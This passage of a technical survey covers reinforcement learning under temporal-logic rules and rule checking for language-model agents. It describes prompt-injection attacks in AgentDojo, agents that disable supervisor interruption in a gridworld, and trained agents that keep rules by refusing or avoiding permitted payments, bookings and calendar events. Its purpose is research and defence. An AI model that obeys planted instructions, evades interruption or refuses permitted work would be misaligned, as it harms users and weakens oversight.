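It uses the third path. This also avoids rewarding the agent for following a path that is impossible because the yellow and green regions don't overlap. For harder tasks, Shah and colleagues also reward the agent for getting closer to the next region, as measured by robustness.

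They tested CyclER in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot tasks. In Zones, a robot has to keep visiting four coloured areas, and it loses reward in hazard areas. In Buttons, it has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and it earns task reward in bonus areas. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state per episode, which is roughly the number of completed rounds, and the average task reward:

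| Training reward | FlatWorld: visits | FlatWorld: reward | Zones: visits | Zones: reward | Buttons: visits | Buttons: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and task reward | 2.0 | 45.3 | 1.8 | −27.8 | 2.6 | 30.4 |
| Sparse rule reward and task reward | 0.0 | 103.4 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 0.0 | 118.8 |
| Sparse rule reward only | 0.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 | −2.7 | 0.6 | 13.2 |

Agents that received the sparse reward along with task reward never completed a round. Neither did two older methods based on robustness, in the two tasks where Shah and colleagues tried them. CyclER agents completed about two rounds per episode but earned less task reward than agents that ignored the rule. The size of this loss is uncertain because the rewards of the agents that ignored the rule varied widely, with a standard deviation of 76.6 in FlatWorld and 143.2 in Buttons.

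The number of visits does not measure the probability of satisfying the rule. An agent that completes two rounds and then enters the blue region has permanently broken the rule, but its two visits still count. The results show that CyclER agents learned to repeat the task, but not how often they would satisfy the whole rule over a long run.

Shah and colleagues also varied the weight in FlatWorld:

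| λ | Visits | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

As the weight rose from 200 to 300, the agent switched from ignoring the rule to following it, and its task reward fell by almost half. This resembles the switch from A to B at 5.71. Raising the weight further made little difference, so a designer gains little from fine-tuning a weight that works.

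### Later methods

CyclER leaves the weight to the designer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust it during training with Lagrange multipliers. Monitors charge a cost when the agent breaks a rule, and each rule k has its own cost limit dₖ and multiplier:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + α(Cₖ − dₖ)),

where Cₖ is the current average cost. The designer can therefore set a separate limit for each rule.

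A cost limit differs from a minimum satisfaction probability because policies with the same average cost can satisfy a rule with different probabilities. If each violation costs 1, a policy that breaks a rule once in 10% of episodes has the same average cost as one that breaks it ten times in 1% of episodes. The first satisfies the rule with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.99. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof also concerns averages over the course of training. It shows that the policy and the multipliers approach the neighbourhood of a point where neither would change, but not that the final policy respects the limits.

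In the CARLA driving simulator, they compared two versions of their method with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO that has a multiplier but doesn't track temporal rules. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a multiplier, no temporal rules | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| Temporal rules, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 | 7.7% |
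| Temporal rules, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 | 23.6% |

The two versions with temporal rules had the lowest collision rates in the table, but their standard deviations were 0.110 and 0.148, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the improvement. The version with the strict limit had an average cost of 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02, while the other stayed within its limit. It is also unclear how much the temporal rules contributed, because one variant that penalised only collisions completed 26.9% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193, though its results varied even more.

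In a second environment, where a robot moves among coloured zones, the new method hit walls in 4.3% to 4.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for ordinary PPO, and received about the same reward. PPO with a multiplier but no temporal rules received the highest reward, 23.2 compared with about 18, but it did so by ignoring the temporal rules.

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), the agent learns to predict whether an action will ever lead to a violation, instead of adding up costs. It then takes the action with the highest value among those it considers safe. One violation is enough to make an action unsafe, which matches the meaning of "always" better than an average cost does. But the agent's reward comes from reaching the goals in the rule, so there is no separate task return to balance against the rule.

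It is too early to say that any of these methods improves on CyclER at the problem CyclER was designed for. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kazemi and colleagues compare their method with it. Zhang's method removes the need to tune the weight by hand, and Kazemi's has a stronger guarantee in small environments, but nobody has shown that either would complete more rounds or earn more reward in Zones or Buttons.

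### Conflict in the task or failure to learn?

A policy trained to keep a rule may earn less because the rule and the task conflict, or because training failed to find a better policy. The total loss is the sum of the two:

J(best) − J(trained) = [J(best) − J(best with the rule)] + [J(best with the rule) − J(trained)]

Here "best with the rule" is the highest return at the required satisfaction probability. The first bracket is the return lost to the rule itself, which no training method can reduce. The second is the return lost to poor training. Suppose an engineer requires a satisfaction probability of 0.96 and training produces D, which returns 5 points less than A. Running B in four episodes out of five and C in the fifth also gives 0.96, with a return of 7. The rule therefore accounts for only 3 of the 5 points lost, and poor training accounts for the other 2.

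Bacchiani found two tasks in which the rule conflicts with the task reward. One is Safe Interruptibility, another of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The agent must reach a goal, but a supervisor may interrupt it on the way. A button disables the interruption, and the rule is to reach the goal without pressing the button. Agents trained only on the task reward pressed it in 47 of 50 training runs and had a satisfaction probability of 0. Agents trained on the rule, with either a sparse or a shaped reward, avoided it in all 50 runs and reached a satisfaction probability of 0.5, the highest possible.

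The maximum satisfaction probability is 0.5 because the supervisor interrupts half of the episodes if the agent doesn't press the button, and an interrupted agent never reaches the goal. Pressing the button roughly doubles the agent's chance of reaching the goal. If the goal is worth G and we ignore step penalties, pressing gives a return of G and a satisfaction probability of 0, while not pressing gives G/2 and 0.5. Not pressing then has the higher weighted sum only if w is greater than G. No policy could meet a required minimum of 0.90, or the certainty that Kalagarla and colleagues require.

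These agents did nothing wrong. Their satisfaction probability is 0.5 because the rule counts every interruption as a failure, even though the purpose of the game is to allow interruptions. The same agents would score 1 under a rule such as "never press the button, and reach the goal unless interrupted".

The other task, Water Tank, involves controlling a valve and comes from earlier work on shielding. Its rule limits the water level and how soon the valve may switch again. Bacchiani computed exactly which policy has the highest task return and found that it breaks the rule because doing so increases the return. The violations therefore aren't due to poor learning. Agents trained on the rule kept it with a probability close to 1 but had a lower return.

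Bacchiani doesn't report the returns for Water Tank, and the difference between them would probably overstate how much return is lost by following the rule. The agents trained on the rule received no task reward, so their training didn't favor the most rewarding of the policies that follow it. In FlatWorld, a CyclER agent trained only on the rule completed 2.2 rounds and earned 27.4, while one that also received task reward completed 2.0 rounds and earned 45.3. Comparing the first agent with one that ignores the rule would greatly overstate the loss.

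In other tasks, the failure is due to training alone. In Whisky-and-Gold, the policy with the highest task return already keeps the rule, so the rule and the return don't conflict. Some agents trained on the task reward still broke the rule, but they just needed longer training. In Zones, agents with the sparse rule reward never completed a round, even without any task reward. CyclER's shaped reward helped, but changing the weight would not have.

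The remedy depends on the cause. If the rule and the task reward inherently conflict, Bacchiani recommends reconsidering the task reward, the rule or the required satisfaction probability before going further. If training is at fault, the engineer should change the reward signal, the exploration method or the length of training. Training on the rule alone is a useful first test, because if the agent still can't follow the rule, the task reward is not the cause.

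In large environments, nobody can compute exactly the best return with or without the rule, so we can only estimate how much return is lost by keeping it. The estimate rises when someone finds a better policy for the task and falls when someone finds a better policy that keeps the rule.

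## How can users see the range of compromises before choosing a policy?

A designer who sets a weight, a minimum probability or an order of priority has to choose the compromise before seeing the resulting policy. A program can instead compute several policies and let the user compare them. Lequen and colleagues do this for an existing policy whose reward function is unknown. The user writes preferences in LTLf, such as "eventually treasure", and the program returns a set of altered policies, some closer to the original and others satisfying more of the preferences. On small grid maps, each run took at most two minutes on a laptop processor.

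### The smallest change that satisfies a preference

Lequen and colleagues define the distance between two policies as the number of states in which they choose different actions:

d(π₁, π₂) = |{s ∈ S : π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)}|

A counterfactual policy satisfies a given set Ψ of preferences while changing the original policy π in as few states as possible:

C(π, Ψ) = argmin d(π′, π), over all policies π′ whose trace from every state satisfies every preference in Ψ.

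Such a policy answers a "what if" question, for example what the agent would do if it also had to fetch the treasure.

Two preferences have four subsets: neither, each one alone, and both. The program should return one policy for each subset, except where a policy that satisfies more preferences is just as close to the original. N preferences can therefore produce up to 2ᴺ policies, or 1,024 for ten preferences. The experiments use at most two preferences, and a user with ten would need help to narrow down the list.

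Taken literally, "from every state" is too strict. No policy can satisfy "always safe" from an unsafe cell, so on a map with such a cell the definition would give no counterfactual policy for this preference. In the experiments, each agent starts from a fixed cell, and only the trace from there matters.

### Rewards for closeness and for preferences

Each preference has its own reward machine. For a co-safety rule such as "eventually treasure", the machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies the rule. For a safety rule such as "always safe", it gives −1 when the agent first breaks the rule and nothing after that. Another machine, with a single state, rewards closeness to the original policy. It gives +1 if the agent takes the same action as that policy and −c otherwise. Lequen and colleagues set c = 5.

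The penalty must be larger than what the agent can earn by wandering. Suppose the agent is n steps from the goal and there is no discounting. Following the original policy earns n points. If the agent first steps back, it loses the penalty of c points and is then n + 1 steps away, so it earns n + 1 − c in total. Each step back therefore gains a point if c = 0, makes no difference if c = 1, and loses 4 points if c = 5.

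This reward only approximates the distance d. The distance counts every state where the policy changed, including states the agent never visits, while the reward counts every step on which the agent departs from the original policy. An agent that departs from it at the same cell on three visits receives three penalties for one changed state.

### Learning several policies at once

With one preference, every policy has a closeness score and a preference score. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the scores of all such policies form the Pareto front. All four delivery-robot policies, A to D, would be on such a front, including D, which no weighted sum selects.

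To find the front, Lequen and colleagues use a version of Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced. Instead of one Q-value for each state and action, Pareto Q-learning stores a set of score vectors, one for each compromise that is still available after the action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ · ND(s′)

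R(s, a) is the average immediate reward vector, and ND(s′) is the set of non-dominated vectors available in the next state. The operator ⊕ adds R(s, a) to each vector in the set.

Suppose the agent is at a fork where the original policy goes right, and there is no discounting. Going right earns (1, 0), one point for closeness and none for the treasure. From the next cell, the agent can earn another (6, 0) without the treasure or (0, 1) with it, for a total of (7, 0) or (1, 1). Going down earns (−5, 0), and the agent can earn another (8, 1) from the next cell, for a total of (3, 1). The program drops (1, 1) because (3, 1) dominates it. The user can then choose between the original policy, at (7, 0), and the treasure route, at (3, 1).

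If the user chooses (3, 1), the program must follow that choice consistently. After each step, it subtracts that step's reward and looks for an action whose set contains the remainder. After the step down, the remainder is (8, 1). Van Moffaert and Nowé show that this is necessary because an agent that picks any non-dominated action at each step can combine parts of different policies into a route that is dominated overall.

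During training, the agent also needs a single number to rank its actions. One option is the hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) that a set of vectors covers above a reference point, usually set at the worst possible scores. For example, with a reference point of (0, −1), the original policy at (7, 0) covers 7 × 1 = 7, and the treasure route at (3, 1) covers 3 × 2 = 6. These areas overlap by 3, so the hypervolume is 7 + 6 − 3 = 10. Lequen and colleagues use this measure to track training progress.

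A high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that the program has found the full range of compromises. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) tested Pareto Q-learning on a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons. In one task, the agent could earn one reward repeatedly and another only once, and the policies on the Pareto front differed in when they collected the one-time reward. Plain Pareto Q-learning found only a couple of these policies, yet its final hypervolume was close to that of a version that found the whole front.

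The better version used each real step to update the estimates for every state of the reward machines. In Cliffwalking, for example, one step could update the estimates both for an agent that has the treasure and for one that doesn't. Each run took 4.6 minutes instead of 1.0. In *Pareto Q-Learning with Reward Machines*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026) also use the machines' structure and report faster convergence than with plain Pareto Q-learning.

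### The Cliffwalking experiments

In Cliffwalking, the agent walks from the bottom-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right, and stepping onto a cliff ends the episode. The original policy takes the shortest path and ignores the treasure. The four maps have between 54 and 130 states, and Lequen and colleagues allowed 20,000 training steps, in episodes of up to 30 steps.

| Map | Preferences | Policies returned |
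|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eventually treasure | 2: the original, and one that fetches the treasure |
| 2 | Eventually treasure; always safe | 4: the original, one for each preference, and one for both |
| 3, treasure on an unsafe cell | Eventually treasure; always safe | 3: the original, and one for each preference |
| 4, cliffs in the centre | Approach a cliff and step away at once; whenever unsafe, be safe at the next step | 3: the original, one for the first preference only, and one for both |

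Lequen and colleagues explain that any other route on map 1 would depart from the original policy more than once or take longer. After a departure, the agent can return to the original policy, which covers every cell. The method needs a complete policy because a single recorded route would give no guidance once the agent had left it.

On map 3, no policy can fetch the treasure without standing on an unsafe cell, so the missing fourth policy correctly indicates a conflict. On a more complicated map, a policy could also be missing because training failed to find it, as in the button task. If the conflict is real, the user may prefer to change the task. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) takes this approach, altering the planning problem instead of the policy.

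On map 4, no separate policy satisfies only the second preference, presumably because the one that satisfies both is at least as close to the original. The second preference also doesn't quite fit the method because, like the alarm rule with a deadline, it isn't a safety rule under the ordinary "next". The reward machine penalises only violations that no later step can repair, so it would not penalise an episode that ends on an unsafe cell.

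The program can list the steps at which each policy differs from the original, to help users compare the policies. Lequen and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear how much these lists help people choose.

### A restaurant policy that finishes sooner

In the Restaurant environment, which has 576 states, a waiter has to serve two tables and clear them afterwards. A table becomes dirty five steps after the waiter serves it. The original policy serves the right table, then the left, waits until both are dirty and then clears them, which takes 27 steps. The user prefers that the two tables never be dirty at the same time.

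The program returned the original policy and one that clears the right table before serving the left. The new policy finishes in 25 steps, two fewer than the original. Training converged after 5,000 steps and about ten seconds. When the preference was instead for the waiter to serve the left table while the right one is still waiting, training converged after 21,000 steps and about seven seconds.

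The 25-step policy is better at the task, but it scores lower on closeness because it departs from the original and has fewer steps in which to match it. Without the preference about dirty tables, the original would dominate the 25-step policy, and the user would never see it. A policy that only corrects a fault in the original is usually dominated too, because it loses points for closeness without gaining any for the preferences.

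Closeness is therefore a poor substitute for task return when the original policy has faults. It also penalizes a harmless pause by the same 5 points as a step that makes the task fail. After a detour, the agent relies on the original policy in states it may rarely have visited during training, where its choices may be bad.

Lequen and colleagues acknowledge that matching individual actions is only a proxy for the original objective. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour but takes more computation. An engineer who still has the task reward could use it in place of the closeness reward, and the front would then show how much return the policy loses for each preference.

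### Is it faster than training a new policy?

Lequen and colleagues' method converged in fewer steps than ordinary Q-learning on maps 1, 2 and 4. They conclude that learning from an existing policy is more efficient than training a new one from scratch. But the comparison favors their method, because it starts with a policy that already solves the task and earns a reward at every step for copying it, while Q-learning has to discover a solution.

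They also had to change the environment for Q-learning. For example, they added a variable that records whether the agent has already visited the treasure, and they note that this made the task harder for the baseline. Their graphs compare the hypervolume of a set of policies with the reward of a single policy. The hypervolume can be high early in training because the original policy contributes much of it (7 of the 10 points in the fork example).

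Map 3 provides better evidence. When Q-learning had only one of the two preferences, the new method converged in no more steps than Q-learning and returned all three policies in the same run. When it had both, Q-learning took longer because it switched between the conflicting preferences before settling on one. In Restaurant, Lequen and colleagues could not train a Q-learning agent in reasonable time, so they could not compare speed. A fairer test would give Q-learning the same reward machines and the same reward for copying the original policy, and count the steps it needs to produce the whole set of policies.

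### Two meanings of "always"

Lequen and colleagues point out that a user who writes "always safe" may mean one of two things. On the strict reading, a single unsafe step is a failure, and further unsafe steps make no difference. On the graded reading, the agent should be safe as often as possible. LTLf can express only the strict reading, and the machine that gives a reward of −1 only once matches that reading. The graded reading would require a machine that gives −1 at every unsafe step.

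Suppose two routes reach an unsafe cell at step 2. The original policy continues along the cliff, while the other route turns away from it:

| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Closeness | Strict reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the cliff | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Away from the cliff | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe | −1 | −1 | −1 |

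The route along the cliff matches the original policy in all five moves and scores 5 for closeness. The other route departs from the policy once and matches it four times, so it scores 4 − 5 = −1. With the strict reward, the route along the cliff dominates, so the program would show the user only that route. With the graded reward, neither route dominates, so the program would show both.

The choice between a strict and a graded reading of a rule determines which compromises the user can see. On map 3, a graded reward could add a policy that fetches the treasure but otherwise stays away from the cliffs. The strict reading suits rules against harm that the agent can't undo, such as a collision, while the graded reading suits rules about noise or speed. Lequen and colleagues plan to add this distinction to their language.

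Discounting also makes the strict reading less exact. With γ = 0.95, as in Cliffwalking, a violation after 20 steps lowers the score by only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 points. An agent can therefore improve its score by breaking the rule later, even though it still breaks the rule.

### Larger and random environments

In all of these experiments, each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, Pareto Q-learning has to store a separate set of vectors for each possible next state and combine the sets, weighting each by how often its state occurs. An action with three possible next states and ten vectors for each gives 10³ = 1,000 combinations before the program removes the dominated ones. Even on their deterministic 5 × 5 grid, Aronis and colleagues limited each set to 50 vectors.

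When rewards are random, a policy may also need to depend on the rewards it has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses one of the two for its second step. If the score is the lower of the two totals, an agent that observes the first reward can always reach (4, 4) and score 4. An agent that doesn't observe it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A policy that depends on past rewards still needs the reward signal after training, which can be a problem if the rewards came from laboratory sensors. For the method of Lequen and colleagues, the labels and a copy of the original policy would be enough to compute the rewards.

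In 2025, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, presented a method for random environments with known transition probabilities. It finds the smallest change to a policy that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. In their example, a client applies for a loan. In 5% of cases, a mistake in the form leads to rejection. The bank accepts half of the other applications immediately and returns the rest for rework. The client then gives up with probability 0.7, and the bank rejects 20% of the resubmitted applications. The probability of rejection is

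0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

The counterfactual policy changes only the decision after a returned application, lowering the probability of giving up from 0.7 to 0.14. This reduces the probability of rejection to about 0.198, just under the limit of 0.2. Kobialka and colleagues can measure the size of a change by the number of states it affects, as Lequen and colleagues do, or by the average or largest change in the action probabilities. The program can also produce several distinct alternatives. It has handled models with thousands of states, though the optimisation problem is hard in general.

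Users can also explore the front by asking for one compromise at a time. Chebyshev scalarisation can select policies that a weighted sum misses. It takes the best value of each objective as an ideal point and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. For the delivery robot, the ideal is a return of 10 and a satisfaction probability of 1. With a weight of 1 on return and 120 on satisfaction, the largest shortfalls are 48 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 5 for D, so the method selects D.

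Van Moffaert and Nowé warn that Q-learning with this measure may not converge to the best policy, because an episode's score is no longer the sum of its steps' scores. *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia, 2026) addresses this with a new update rule based on the same idea. The paper proves that the rule's estimates converge to a set that covers the front, and that the policy for any given preference is approximately Pareto-optimal. These policies are deterministic, so the user can have a compromise like D in every episode, without switching between B and C.

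## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent answers customers, moves money or edits files by writing messages and calling software tools. Developers can check those tool calls against logical rules, block some calls and train the model on the results. In experiments published in 2026, agents usually broke fewer rules when developers did this, and often completed more tasks. But some agents improved partly because they stopped using the tools that the rules restrict. In other tests, agents without such checks broke rules they had just read because they could not finish the task without breaking them.

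### Traces of messages and tool calls

The trace of such an agent is the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one conversation. A labelling function turns these into facts such as "the customer confirmed". An airline might have the rule "cancel a booking only after the customer confirms", which in temporal logic is

¬cancel W confirm

The operator W, "weak until", works like "until", except that the confirmation need never come as long as the agent never cancels.

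This formula is too weak for a customer with two bookings. Suppose the customer has bookings 17 and 18 and confirms only the cancellation of 17. If the agent then cancels both, the trace keeps the rule, because a confirmation came before either cancellation. The designer needs a rule that covers each booking separately:

∀b: ¬cancel(b) W confirm(b)

First-order temporal logic can express rules about every object or at least one object. On this trace, the rule holds for booking 17 and fails for booking 18.

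For language-model agents, task success takes the place of task return. If an agent earns 1 for completing its task and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its success rate. The success rate and the violation rate alone don't determine how often the agent completes a task without breaking a rule. If it succeeds in 40% of tasks and breaks a rule in 10%, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore treats this share, the safe success rate, as the main measure of enforcement.

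### Scoring and checking tool calls

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a first-order temporal language for writing rules about tool calls. They use the same rules to score agents, check calls before execution and train a model. Their trace records the name, arguments, result and position of each call, so a rule could take account of a customer's confirmation only if a tool recorded it. The language has ready-made conditions, such as "the agent called this tool exactly twice" or "the first call to this tool came before the first call to that one". Designers can combine these using temporal operators and the quantifiers "for every" and "for some". To evaluate a "for every" rule, a program collects the relevant objects from the trace, such as the numbers a tool returned, and checks the rule for each one.

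Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules)/(total weight of all rules).

Suppose the rules are "confirm before cancelling" with weight 3, "cancel exactly once" with weight 3 and "cancel the booking the customer named" with weight 1.5. An agent that cancels the right booking once, without confirming first, scores 1 − 3/7.5 = 0.6. Partial credit is useful for training, but an average score can hide the violation that matters most to the customer.

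To check an agent while it works, a program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests the rules that an unfinished trace can break. It leaves rules such as "eventually send a receipt" until the end. Unlike a shield, the program has no model of the environment, so it can't predict whether a call will lead to a violation later.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic, and an ideal run takes 2 to 50 tool calls. A program generates the rules for each task from its ideal run.

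They compared two forms of enforcement with no enforcement. Under "block and warn", the program refuses a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Under "soft block", the agent can't override a refusal, and repeated violations of the same rule end the run. The table shows average compliance scores over 360 runs per model and setting:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
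|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest scores without enforcement, and their scores fell by 4.5 and 1.3 points out of 100. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the warnings disrupt models that already follow the procedure well, but they don't explain in general when enforcement helps. Soft block lowered the scores of three models because ending a run prevents the agent from recovering from its mistakes.

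Block and warn also raised the share of correct answers by about 2 percentage points on average. This is a favourable case because the rules describe a procedure that leads to the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much task success an agent would lose under a rule that conflicts with its task.

Even here, compliance and success often diverged. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much higher compliance score but was correct in only 43.3% of runs. Agents often made calls in parallel when the procedure required them in sequence, which breaks an ordering rule without necessarily changing the answer.

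### Using the compliance score as a reward

Elkoussy and Perez also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 simplified tasks with GRPO, one of the optimisers used for the driving model trained on Highway Code rules. The reward was

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × e^(−d),

where d measures how far the agent's calls differ from the ideal run. Inserting, deleting or replacing a tool call adds 1 to d, and using the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. An agent that answers correctly and keeps all the rules but makes one extra call would therefore earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 0.84.

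| Test tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen procedures (39 tasks) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On unseen procedures, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 points. The model also improved with unfamiliar tool names, so it seems to have learned something about following procedures in general. On the full benchmark, it needed 9.1 calls per task instead of 50.5, because it no longer cycled through tools without making progress. It still solved none of the tasks with branches inside nested loops.

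It is unclear how much of this came from the compliance score, because training also rewarded correct answers and copying the ideal run. The experiment also tested only one small model, with artificial tools that never fail.

### Learning from a rule checker's verdicts

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) studies a setting in which breaking a rule can help an attacker. The tasks come from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel and office work. While doing a user's task, the agent reads text through its tools, and that text may contain instructions from an outsider. The agent should do what the user asked and ignore the outsider's instructions.

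A program compiled a written policy for each environment into a rule checker. One rule refuses a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's records. The checker tracks which text came from the user, so planted text can't pass as a user's request. Yu uses its verdicts to train the agent:

1. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempts the training tasks several times. The checker goes through all 2,351 runs and marks every call it would refuse.
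2. Yu fine-tunes the model on a sample of the runs that completed the task without a refused call.
3. From the same runs, Yu builds 113 pairs. Each pairs a clean success with a run of the same task that contains a refused call, cut off right after that call. The model then learns to prefer the clean run.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its standard loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))]),

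where π₀ is the model after step 2, π is the model in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Yu sets β to 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the good run and halves that of the bad one, the bracket is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. An additional term rewards the model for imitating the good run.

The table shows results on tasks that Yu held out from training, with hostile text present and the checker switched off. The last four rows differ only in the bad runs used in step 3:

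| Training | Task success | Successful attacks | Runs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 40.2% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Bad runs chosen by the checker | 39.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Any failed runs | 45.1% | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Failed runs without violations | 41.0% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 40.2% | 0.4% | 22.0% |

Full training cut the share of runs that break a rule from 37.2% to 10.3%, while task success rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. At least 39.9 − 10.3 = 29.6% of runs after training must therefore have succeeded without breaking a rule, whereas before training every successful run could have broken one.

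### What the control experiments show

Whether preference training reduces violations depends on the examples it uses. In the control, where the bad examples were failed runs without violations, 31.9% of the trained agent's runs still broke a rule. When Yu picked failed runs without using the checker, 55% of them contained violations, and the trained agent's violation rate fell in between. The trained agent committed fewer violations when there were more of them among the bad examples.

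Labels showing which attacks succeeded were less useful than the checker's verdicts. Using the labels prevented attacks equally well but left 22.0% of runs with a violation. Only 34 of the 63 runs labelled bad because an attack succeeded contained a call that the checker would refuse, and an agent can also break the policy when no attack succeeds.

Yu had fewer pairs for some controls, but this doesn't explain the difference. With the checker's pairs reduced to 73 to match the violation-free control, only 6.2% of runs broke a rule. Cutting off the bad runs at a random point instead of at the refused call raised violations from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single training run. This suggests that marking the exact call helps, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

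Training on the checker's choices halved the remaining violations, but task success was about 5 points lower than the 45.1% reached by the control trained on any failed runs. The comparison with the untrained model does not show this loss.

The improvement carried over to new conditions. The violation rate fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack absent from training. When Yu trained only on banking and travel tasks, the rate on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, although some tools and rule conditions in the office tasks resembled those in the travel tasks.

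### Following rules by avoiding actions

The average success rate hides a large loss on travel tasks. The table shows one training run:

| Environment | Success before | Success after | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 40.0% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 33.3% | 16.7% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Office work | 34.8% | 46.0% | 34.8% | 14.1% |

Office work makes up over 60% of the test cases, so its gain outweighs the loss on travel. On travel tasks that require the agent to change something, success fell from 64.3% to 0%. These tasks involve creating a calendar event, which the trained agent no longer did. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

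The trade-off is clearer in a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but its task success also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

Yu explains that a model can learn when an action is allowed only if the training runs include both permitted and forbidden uses of it. Otherwise it may learn to avoid the tool. None of the clean training runs contained a payment. The checker had refused the only successful payments, even though the user had asked for them. Having both kinds of example isn't always enough, because the training runs contained 25 permitted calendar events.

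The agent still took some permitted actions. Yu built 41 pairs of situations that differed only in whether the next action was permitted. After training, the agent took the forbidden action in none of the pairs, down from 56.1%, and the permitted action in 24.4%, up from 19.5%. The permitted actions it took were all payments or emails. It never made a hotel reservation or created a calendar event, even when permitted.

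The same method failed on a set of airline customer-service tasks, where the agent may change a booking only after the customer confirms. Before any training, 88.5% of the model's changes broke a rule. After preference training, the agent made no changes in 60 conversations, so it broke no rules, but it completed 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 40.0% for the version before preference training. Success depends on the final state of the database, so the trained agent could complete only tasks that required no change.

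Elkoussy and Perez found another case of vacuous satisfaction, where an agent keeps a rule only because the rule never applies. They asked agents where to find certain functions in Python projects, with the rule that every name, file path or number in the answer must have appeared in a tool result. An answer that mentions none of these keeps the rule automatically. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of answers that kept the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the increase came from refusals, and only 3.4% of all answers both kept the rule and were correct.

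A designer could instead leave the agent untrained and rely on the checker. In Yu's tests, this stopped the attacks, but task success fell from 35.5% to 32.2%, and from 33.3% to 19.0% on travel tasks. Yu recommends training the agent and keeping the checker on. After training, the checker intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%.

### Labelling facts with a model and judging rules with a monitor

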